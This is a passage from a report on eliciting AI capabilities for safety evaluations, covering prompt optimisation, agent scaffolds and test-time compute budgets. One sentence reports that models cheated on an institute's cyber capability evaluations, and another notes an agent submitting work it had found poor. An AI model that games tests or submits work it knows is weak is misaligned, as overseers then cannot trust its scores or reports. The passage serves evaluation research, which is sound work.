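Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, replied within days with *Steering at the Frontier* (2023), which applied Medprompt to the full MMLU. This raised GPT-4's score to 89.1% with five calls to the model per question and 89.56% with twenty. Microsoft's researchers then added simpler prompts and used GPT-4's confidence in each candidate answer to choose between the answers. This version, Medprompt+, scored 90.10%.

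| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Vote over 32 chains of reasoning | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Same vote, with fallback to a direct answer | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| Medprompt, 5 calls | not reported | 89.1% |
| Medprompt, 20 calls | not reported | 89.56% |
| Medprompt+ | not reported | 90.10% |

Microsoft's final lead of 0.06 points amounts to about eight of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, well within statistical error. Prompting made a much larger difference, raising Gemini Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 3.7. Gemini Ultra's best method removed about 39% of its errors, and GPT-4's removed about 27%.

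Nobody in this exchange put the same amount of work into both models, so the results don't show that the better model was simply the one with the better prompt. Microsoft had no result for Gemini Ultra with Medprompt. Microsoft said its whole effort on GPT-4 took "just a couple of days", so the model's previous best published score, 86.4%, was noticeably below what skilled people could quickly get from it.

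### Automated prompt search

People can now automate the search for effective prompts. The search proposes variants of a prompt, scores them on a development set, keeps the good ones and revises them. GEPA, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses a language model to write the revisions.

1. The tester supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of tasks with a way to score them, and a budget of trials. A trial is one attempt at one task, including its scoring. GEPA divides the tasks into one group for learning from mistakes and another for choosing between prompts.
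2. GEPA picks a prompt to improve. It doesn't always take the one with the best average. For every task in the second group it notes which prompts scored highest, and it then draws at random from these leaders, favouring those that lead on more tasks.
3. It runs the chosen prompt on a small batch from the first group and records the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program.
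4. A language model reads this record along with the prompt, works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same small batch. If it does no better than its parent, GEPA discards it. Otherwise GEPA scores it on the whole second group and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the second group. The tester then measures it on a separate test set.

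The selection rule in step 2 keeps the search from getting stuck. A prompt with a mediocre average may contain the one instruction that works for a particular kind of task, and later revisions can build on that instruction. On four benchmarks, GEPA's rule raised the score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points from always revising the prompt with the best average.

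Agrawal and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on six benchmarks. The last column of the table shows its scores with prompts that GEPA had developed entirely on Qwen3 8B.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA | GEPA prompt from Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
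| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without revealing private data) | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| Average | 53.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 |

GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, using between 1,839 and 7,051 trials per benchmark. It used most of these trials to score candidate prompts and learned from only hundreds of them. Reinforcement learning with 24,000 trials per benchmark raised the same model's average to 48.9, but it did better than GEPA on AIME.

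The gains depend partly on how poor the starting prompts were. For one step of the HotpotQA system, the starting prompt was a single line telling the model to write a search query based on the question and a summary of the documents already found. GEPA's version is a page long. It explains that the first search has probably covered only one of the things the question asks about, and that the new query should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A competent engineer would have written something similar, and the gain over that prompt would have been smaller.

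The content of these prompts also explains why they carried over so well from one model to another when layouts did not. Any model that can follow advice on how to search can benefit from it, whereas the effect of a colon depends on the quirks of a particular model. However, a prompt might supply an ability rather than bring it out. GEPA learns its advice from scored failures, so a long optimised prompt can contain knowledge about the task that the model lacked. General advice on strategy still seems closer to telling a model to act as a professional translator than to handing it a dictionary, because the model must work out each new query itself. For an evaluator concerned with misuse, the result matters either way, because someone able to run a few thousand trials could find the same prompt.

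### Comparing models after unequal effort

Let C be the score a model would reach with the best elicitation and g its elicitation gap, so that its measured score is C − g. The measured difference between models A and B is then

(C_A − g_A) − (C_B − g_B) = (C_A − C_B) − (g_A − g_B).

If the two gaps are equal, they cancel, and the comparison is sound even though both scores are too low. If the tester worked harder on A, g_A is probably the smaller gap and A's lead is exaggerated. When Gemini Ultra was announced, it led the previous best MMLU score, held by GPT-4, by 3.6 points. GPT-4 later scored 3.7 points higher with Medprompt+, so its gap at the earlier score had been at least 3.7 points, enough to account for the whole lead.

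Using one fixed prompt for every model can underestimate some models more than others. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared the standard prompts of HELM, a public evaluation framework, with four other prompting methods on six models. The better prompts raised scores by 6% on average and changed the models' ranking on five of seven benchmarks. Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gain for the compute it used, and automated prompt optimisers added smaller gains.

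It is fairer to run a separate prompt search for each model, with the same development set and number of trials, and compare the results on a test set. Even with equal effort, the search may still bring one model closer to its best score than another. Agrawal and colleagues used identical settings on two models to test an optional GEPA step that merges parts of two successful prompts. The step raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 65.2 to 66.4 and lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4.

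This matters less when the lead is large. The 42-point difference between GPT-5 and the small DeepSeek model on the law school test is far larger than any prompting effect Ku found there. But if better prompts add six points on a benchmark, a lead of two or three points doesn't show which model is more capable. Similarly, if prompts have improved since an old model was tested for a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs to retest it with the new prompts before attributing a new model's higher score to the model itself.

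## How much do tools and scaffolds add?

Tools and a scaffold can let a model open files and run programs, which no prompt can do. Evaluators have found that changing them can leave a model's score unchanged or move it by almost 40 percentage points. The gain depends heavily on how good the original scaffold was.

### The agent loop

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), from the research programme MATS and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Its instructions include an example task of finding how many days have passed since 2 April 2019.

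1. The model writes that it needs today's date, then writes a command that prints it. Special tags mark the command.
2. The scaffold finds the tags, runs the command and adds the result, 25 July 2024, to the text.
3. The scaffold sends the longer text back to the model, which writes a short Python program to subtract one date from the other.
4. The scaffold runs the program and adds its output, 1941.
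5. The model submits 1941 as its answer, and the scaffold ends the run.

One turn of the loop is an action and its result. ReAct, a widely used simple scaffold, does little more than repeat such turns.

The scaffold from Pimpale and colleagues stops after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. When the text grows too long for the model, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages but keeps the instructions, so an agent on a long task may lose information it found earlier.

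Richer scaffolds are designed to prevent such failures. In Triframe, a scaffold from METR, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions, and others compare the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, runs a simple main loop but can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, is closer to ReAct but has a better file editor. Both come with long prompts, which include instructions to keep a to-do list. Other scaffolds store notes between steps, supply written guidance for particular kinds of task, or have the model criticise its own work.

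There is little evidence on which of these parts matter most. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one experiment in which an automated process improved a scaffold (also called a harness) that started with only a command line. Long-term memory added 5.6 points, tools added 3.3, and middleware, the software between the model and its tools, added 2.2. The new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points.

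### Compute-equivalent gain

A five-point gain on one benchmark may be harder to achieve than a ten-point gain on another. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into training compute, the amount of computing that goes into training a model. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

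1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C, but with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide to get the gain, C′/C.

Ideally, developers would have trained each of these models with the least compute that could achieve its performance.

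In one example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked one. This combination outperformed a version with 175 billion weights that gave a single answer. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so generating many solutions and picking one improved performance more than that increase in training compute did.

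When the published results included no such pair, Davidson and colleagues sometimes extrapolated. For example, a better way of training the judge raised scores on another mathematics test by 8 points, while 200 times as much training compute raised them by 20. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better training method is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

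| Enhancement | Type of task | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Language understanding | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Several kinds of reasoning | More than 9 | About 10 times |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Facts, arithmetic and dates | More than 20 | About the same |
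| LATS (a scaffold that searches through possible actions) | Short programming problems | More than 10 | About 80 times |
| A trained judge choosing among 100 solutions | Mathematical word problems | More than 26 | About 200 times |

Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Any extra training they required typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. At the time, this was strong evidence that people without the money to train a leading model could improve one considerably.

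The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Most of their figures are lower bounds from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose tests that suited their methods. The gains were also often narrow. For example, Toolformer did no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

A high figure can also mean that extra training compute improved the models little. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning came from a family of models in which the largest had too little training data for its size. This weakened the largest model and so made the prompting technique look better by comparison. Davidson and colleagues got much lower figures when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

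The measure also fails for many agents. If a task requires running code or browsing the web, no amount of training would let a model do it without tools, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent with another instead, and most later work does this with ordinary scores.

### Gains from training and gains from scaffolding

In 2024, METR tried to separate the effect of a developer's post-training (the further training after pre-training) from the effect of a better scaffold. It ran agents on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty computer system and answering questions that required research. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution needed.

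METR first put three versions of GPT-4 into the same basic scaffold. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR reports the difference as 26 points, presumably because it rounded the two scores. OpenAI's post-training therefore improved the agent about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

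METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It adopted OpenAI's format for calling tools, added tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning, and finally added the second model that chose among eight proposed actions. The success rate rose by 8 points to 38%. This gain was not statistically significant, but each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so the true gain could also have been well above 8.

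The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and it included some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at them occasionally. But the experiment may understate what a determined outsider could add, because METR had limited access for fine-tuning and left several obvious techniques untried. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 for tasks like these, which would leave less room for improvement than on dangerous tasks. That matters because METR ran the experiment partly to inform how large a safety margin evaluators should add.

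Scaffolds could also make a model perform worse. METR tried two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same GPT-4 model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold.

### The same model at 33% and 62%

A year later, Pimpale and colleagues reported a much larger difference. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix real reported problems in open-source software and pass the tests written for the original fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems when run in their simple scaffold and 62.2% when run in the best public scaffold for that model.

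Their scaffold attempted each problem once, with only brief instructions specific to the benchmark. The top scaffolds usually gave the model more tools or computing, and often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. METR had not used its tasks to develop its agents, whereas many teams had competed to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. The 29-point difference therefore reflects a lot of effort on one known benchmark, and an evaluator with a new test shouldn't expect as much from a few weeks of work.

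Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores with low elicitation, meaning their own scaffold, and with high elicitation, which also drew on the best public results. They used models' release dates to predict their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then used the ratings to predict benchmark scores. For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. They expected scores to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, probably because people had put far less work into that benchmark.

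The low forecast was much too low. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with only a command line, reached 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. OpenHands, a much fuller scaffold, reached 77.6% with a Claude Opus model of the same generation. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the new reasoning models. By the end of 2025, a simple scaffold with a new model scored well above the best scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

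### Do companies' own scaffolds work better?

In February 2026, METR measured the time horizons of two models in both its own scaffolds and the companies' products. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. Many people had assumed that METR was underestimating models by using its own scaffolds.

METR found no significant difference for either model. It recalculated the horizons many times on random resamples of the results, and Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, in case the first limit had held it back, and the horizon barely changed.

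METR thinks the products gained little because their makers designed them for users who check on the work as it proceeds. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to make further changes, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

The result doesn't rule out a moderate advantage. METR had some technical problems with its adapted versions of the products, and it didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better. It doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could matter to a safety assessment.

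*AgencyBench* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's agent software than in the benchmark's own general scaffold, but the comparison covered only ten scenarios. METR also used a different baseline, comparing the products with scaffolds that already worked well on its tasks.

A larger comparison supports METR's finding for newer models. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, ran 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant when the saved records contradict each other. They used Claude Code, Codex and three scaffolds from other developers. These are the success rates of the five best models:

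| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic models in the table did best in its own company's scaffold. The OpenAI and Google models all scored lowest in Claude Code. The median difference between a model's best and worst scaffold is 9.6 points, or 3.8 excluding Claude Code. For these models, avoiding an unsuitable scaffold mattered more than using the developer's own.

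### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), argue that asking which scaffold someone is using sometimes makes nearly as much sense as asking which model. They analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent tests. The leaderboard typically runs models both in a general scaffold and in one made for the benchmark.

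In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance otherwise falls about tenfold a year, so the change is worth roughly two years of progress. In their analysis, the benchmark and the cost of the run explained about half of the variation in accuracy, and adding the scaffold to these two factors improved the explanation more than adding the model did.

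The effects differed between tasks. One scaffold for scientific programming, which has the model debug its own code, consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. When the scaffold changed, any two models kept the same order only 58% of the time. If the two rankings were unrelated, this figure would be 50%.

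Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend on the general scaffold used for comparison. Some specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks. In addition, the researchers' statistical test holds cost constant. Better models often cost more, so the cost of a run may already account for part of the difference between models.

Koc and colleagues compared raw success rates and got a different answer. Across the 18 models they ran in all five scaffolds, the typical gap between the best and worst model in one scaffold was 47.9 points, while the typical gap between the best and worst scaffold for one model was 8.3. Among the five best models, however, the gap between models shrank to 7.9 points, and the gap between scaffolds was 9.6.

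The answer therefore depends on which models are being compared. The choice between a leading model and a small, cheap one should matter far more than the scaffold, but the scaffold can decide the ranking when models are close. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro when they all used the same scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, xAI's Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points just by switching to xAI's own scaffold.

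### When the scaffold makes a large difference

Changing the scaffold matters most when the new one supplies something the task requires or the old one hinders the model. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second case. It tested ten models in seven scaffolds on office and software tasks. For nine of the models, the average score varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across scaffolds, but the tenth, a fairly small open model called Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one scaffold and 25.9 in another. Yao and colleagues traced failures to the model's choice of tools and to runs in which it recovered from an error but didn't finish the work.

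Small models can also gain a lot from scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had stronger models build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and tested it on questions about what people in a situation know and believe. With many of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4 with no scaffold.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found large differences between scaffolds, even for a leading model. It compared ReAct with two structured scaffolds, one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing, and another that wrote a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold.

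This 28-point gap is hard to interpret, partly because it excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The tools also differed: ReAct had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Comparing the structured scaffolds with each other is fairer because they shared the same tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the three roles. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on the easier questions when it planned first, about 23 points below its best result.

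A model can also get similar total scores in two scaffolds while solving different tasks in each. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined agents that try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 read images directly in 3% of its runs in Claude Code and 62% in another scaffold. An evaluator who uses only one scaffold could miss a dangerous ability that would appear in another, even if the average scores are the same.

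### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

The effect of the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified scores appears to have shrunk. The survey of agent design reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different public scaffolds, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Part of the smaller range comes from the difference between the two Opus models. Yao and colleagues also found that, across their ten models, higher-scoring models varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.76).

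Training is a plausible reason, since models that have already learned to plan, use tools and check their work need less help from a scaffold to do so. Developers can also train a model in many different scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, suggests that varied tools and formats in the training data help explain the model's steady performance across scaffolds.

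Part of the narrowing may come from tests that are too easy for the stronger models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 repaired coding tasks. Across scaffolds, the scores of the two stronger models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, varied by 0.9 and 1.7 points, while those of the weaker one, Inkling, varied by 7.5. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have added at most five points. Kimi K3 still used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

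On harder tests, there is less sign that scaffolds matter less as models improve. The best models in *ShellBench* failed more than a third of their attempts, and their scores varied with the scaffold at least as much as those of the other models. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. This held for the Claude models on GAIA's easier questions, but on the harder ones the most capable, Opus 4.7, had the largest gap between scaffolds. However, he ran every model with built-in reasoning switched off, which may have made the planning scaffolds unusually helpful.

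The measured effect of a scaffold also depends on how success is scored. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in *Harness-Bench*, and its score varied little between scaffolds when Yao and colleagues gave partial credit. But the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 percentage points.

With a strong model, an evaluator can usually expect a modest gain from replacing one competent general scaffold with another, and a larger gain if the first scaffold lacks an important tool or suits the model badly. Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choice on another. Compared with using one good scaffold for every model, this raised the rate of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points and left the average score almost unchanged. Trying a second scaffold is therefore an easy way to catch a serious mismatch, but a long search for the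 best existing one may add little.

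## How does measured ability change with the computing spent on a task?

An evaluator can let the model use more test-time compute, the computing it does while working on a task, without changing the prompt or scaffold. In serial search, the model makes one long attempt, during which it can explore and correct its mistakes. In parallel search, it makes many separate attempts, and the evaluator counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. More compute raises scores by over ten points on some benchmarks and by almost nothing on others.

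### Many separate attempts

For a task that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. A tester who ran the model once would almost certainly record a failure.

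The formula holds for a single task, so a benchmark's average score can't be used as p. If a model solves half the tasks 4% of the time and the other half never, its average is also 2%, but with a hundred attempts at each task it would solve only about 49% of them.

In a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. AlphaCode, an early code-writing system, had an accuracy close to zero with one try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. METR (2026) quotes both results in a review of ways to measure agents' ability.

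Extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one succeeded. Someone with a hundred conflicting answers to a history question may have no way to check them, and a majority vote would discard a correct answer that appears only twice. Brown and colleagues found that where no automatic check existed, the results of voting and of using trained graders stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

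The check also has to be accurate. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in a hundred. A check can also pass a solution that breaks the rules of the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### One long attempt

In a long attempt, the model can build on what it has already found, but the scaffold resends the whole transcript at every turn, so token use grows much faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth turn sends about 100,000, and the run has used about 5 million in total.

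*AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), which proposes a way to cut agents' carbon emissions, found that input made up 99.1% of the tokens its agents used. Most of that input was text the provider had already processed and stored. At that ratio, a model with a budget of 10 million total tokens can write only about 90,000 tokens. A limit on total tokens is therefore much stricter than a limit of the same size on output tokens.

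### An experiment on seven benchmarks

The broadest test of larger budgets comes from AISI. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The benchmarks were

- FrontierMath, 12 expert-level mathematics problems;
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 specialist questions from many disciplines;
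- TerminalBench, 86 tasks that an agent carries out from a command line;
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 repairs to real software;
- HealthBench Hard, 100 medical conversations, which a second model marks against doctors' criteria.

They added AISI's existing results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the number of models to twelve. One benchmark is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

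All six models ran in the same simple ReAct scaffold, with three changes meant to let them use more computing. Each run had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. When the text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, although a second model ended the run if several submissions in a row meant the same thing.

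McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each of two conditions. In the first, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the second, called oracle feedback, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity results all came from runs with oracle feedback.

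To draw a capability curve, they recorded each run's best score, sᵢ, and the number of tokens, κᵢ, that the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's own curve is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the capability curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(t).

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Three runs succeed, after 0.4 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and two never do. The curve of success rate against tokens used is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would have reported 20%. The curve can't fall, because it counts each run's best score so far, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

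McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own budget limit with the score at a typical published budget. The fourth column gives the average gain and its spread across models. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, a calculation that is not in the paper.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
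|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench budget grew by only 37%, and for its size that increase helped almost as much as the tenfold increase on FrontierMath. TerminalBench may therefore have more left to gain from extra tokens than SWE-Bench Pro, even though their raw gains look similar. More tokens clearly made almost no difference on HealthBench, where a 625-fold increase added a third of a point. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam may be somewhat overstated, because the published limit of 64,000 applies to output tokens and the curve counts all tokens.

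### Why AISI also reports a 25% gain on software tasks

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 blog post on the same work, gives a very different figure for software. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, but doesn't specify whether that means percentage points or a relative increase.

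The two results are compatible because they cover different token ranges. The paper's measurements start at 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench. On SWE-Bench Pro they start at 16 million, beyond where the blog post's measurements end. By then the models had already made most of their gains.

The fair starting point depends on how other people run these tests. Neither benchmark has a standard token limit, so McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert published limits on time or turns into tokens. The resulting ranges were 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 million to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and they measured the gain from the top of each range. The top of the TerminalBench range corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but the median task has a limit of 15 minutes. An evaluator who uses the ordinary limits is probably much closer to 1 million tokens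 than to 7 million, so the larger gain is the relevant one for that evaluator.

### How much growth is left at the limit?

A curve that is still rising when the budget runs out gives only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth from the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score in percentage points and cap is the largest budget tested. If a model scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at 10 million, then g = 1.5/0.301, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. If the trend continued, 100 million tokens would bring the score to about 66.5%. They treat a curve as having levelled off when g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

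By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten tested on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the newer ones, which mostly kept improving.

On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, got stuck early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had few steps left to complete. So a flat curve can mean that the model can't get any further or that the test is too short to show more improvement.

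On a small benchmark, one lucky run can decide whether a model counts as still improving by this measure. With 12 problems and ten runs of each, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.83 points to a model's FrontierMath score and makes g about 2.8.

### Repeated answers and feedback

Letting the models answer again raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The average gain from the first submission to the best one ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Oracle feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't try each option in turn. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but its effect on the other three benchmarks was not statistically significant.

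An evaluator should give a model oracle feedback only if the person who might misuse the model would have something similar. An attacker learns at once whether a stolen password works, but someone planning to make a toxin gets no such feedback, or gets it only after weeks of laboratory work.

Even without feedback, the scoring was generous. It credited a run if any of the model's answers was right, although the model didn't know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which they explain by saying that models kept a correct answer once they had it. That explanation can apply only to the last submission, because even without feedback, allowing further submissions had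 raised the score there by 12.7 points over the first submission alone. In a small pilot, a language model choosing among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Finding a correct answer and recognising it are separate abilities, but an ordinary score does not distinguish between them. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) contrasts a run in which no part of the agent produces a correct proof with one in which the agent already has a correct proof in memory but submits a flawed revision. Both runs score zero. More computing might help the first, but improving the second would require a better way to choose which proof to submit.

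*Thinking Before Thinking* also recommends reporting what share of its budget an agent used, because a larger budget does nothing for an agent that stops early. In AISI's experiment, more than 90% of runs without feedback on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and fewer than 8% used up their tokens. Some of the curves may therefore be flat because models stopped producing new ideas, or wrongly treated the task as finished, long before the budget ran out. A scaffold that prompted them to try new approaches might have produced better results with the same budget.

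### One long run or ten short ones?

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that could use all of a fixed budget with ten runs that could each use a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The last column shows the gain from dividing the budget.

| Benchmark | Further submissions, no feedback | Further submissions, oracle feedback | Ten short runs in place of one long run |
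|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 |

Short runs helped most on the two benchmarks made up of questions answered without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did better than one long run once the total passed about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, ten runs did better only when the total reached 9 million to 10 million tokens, or nearly a million per run. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which are among the newest models, all solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten short runs than with one long one.

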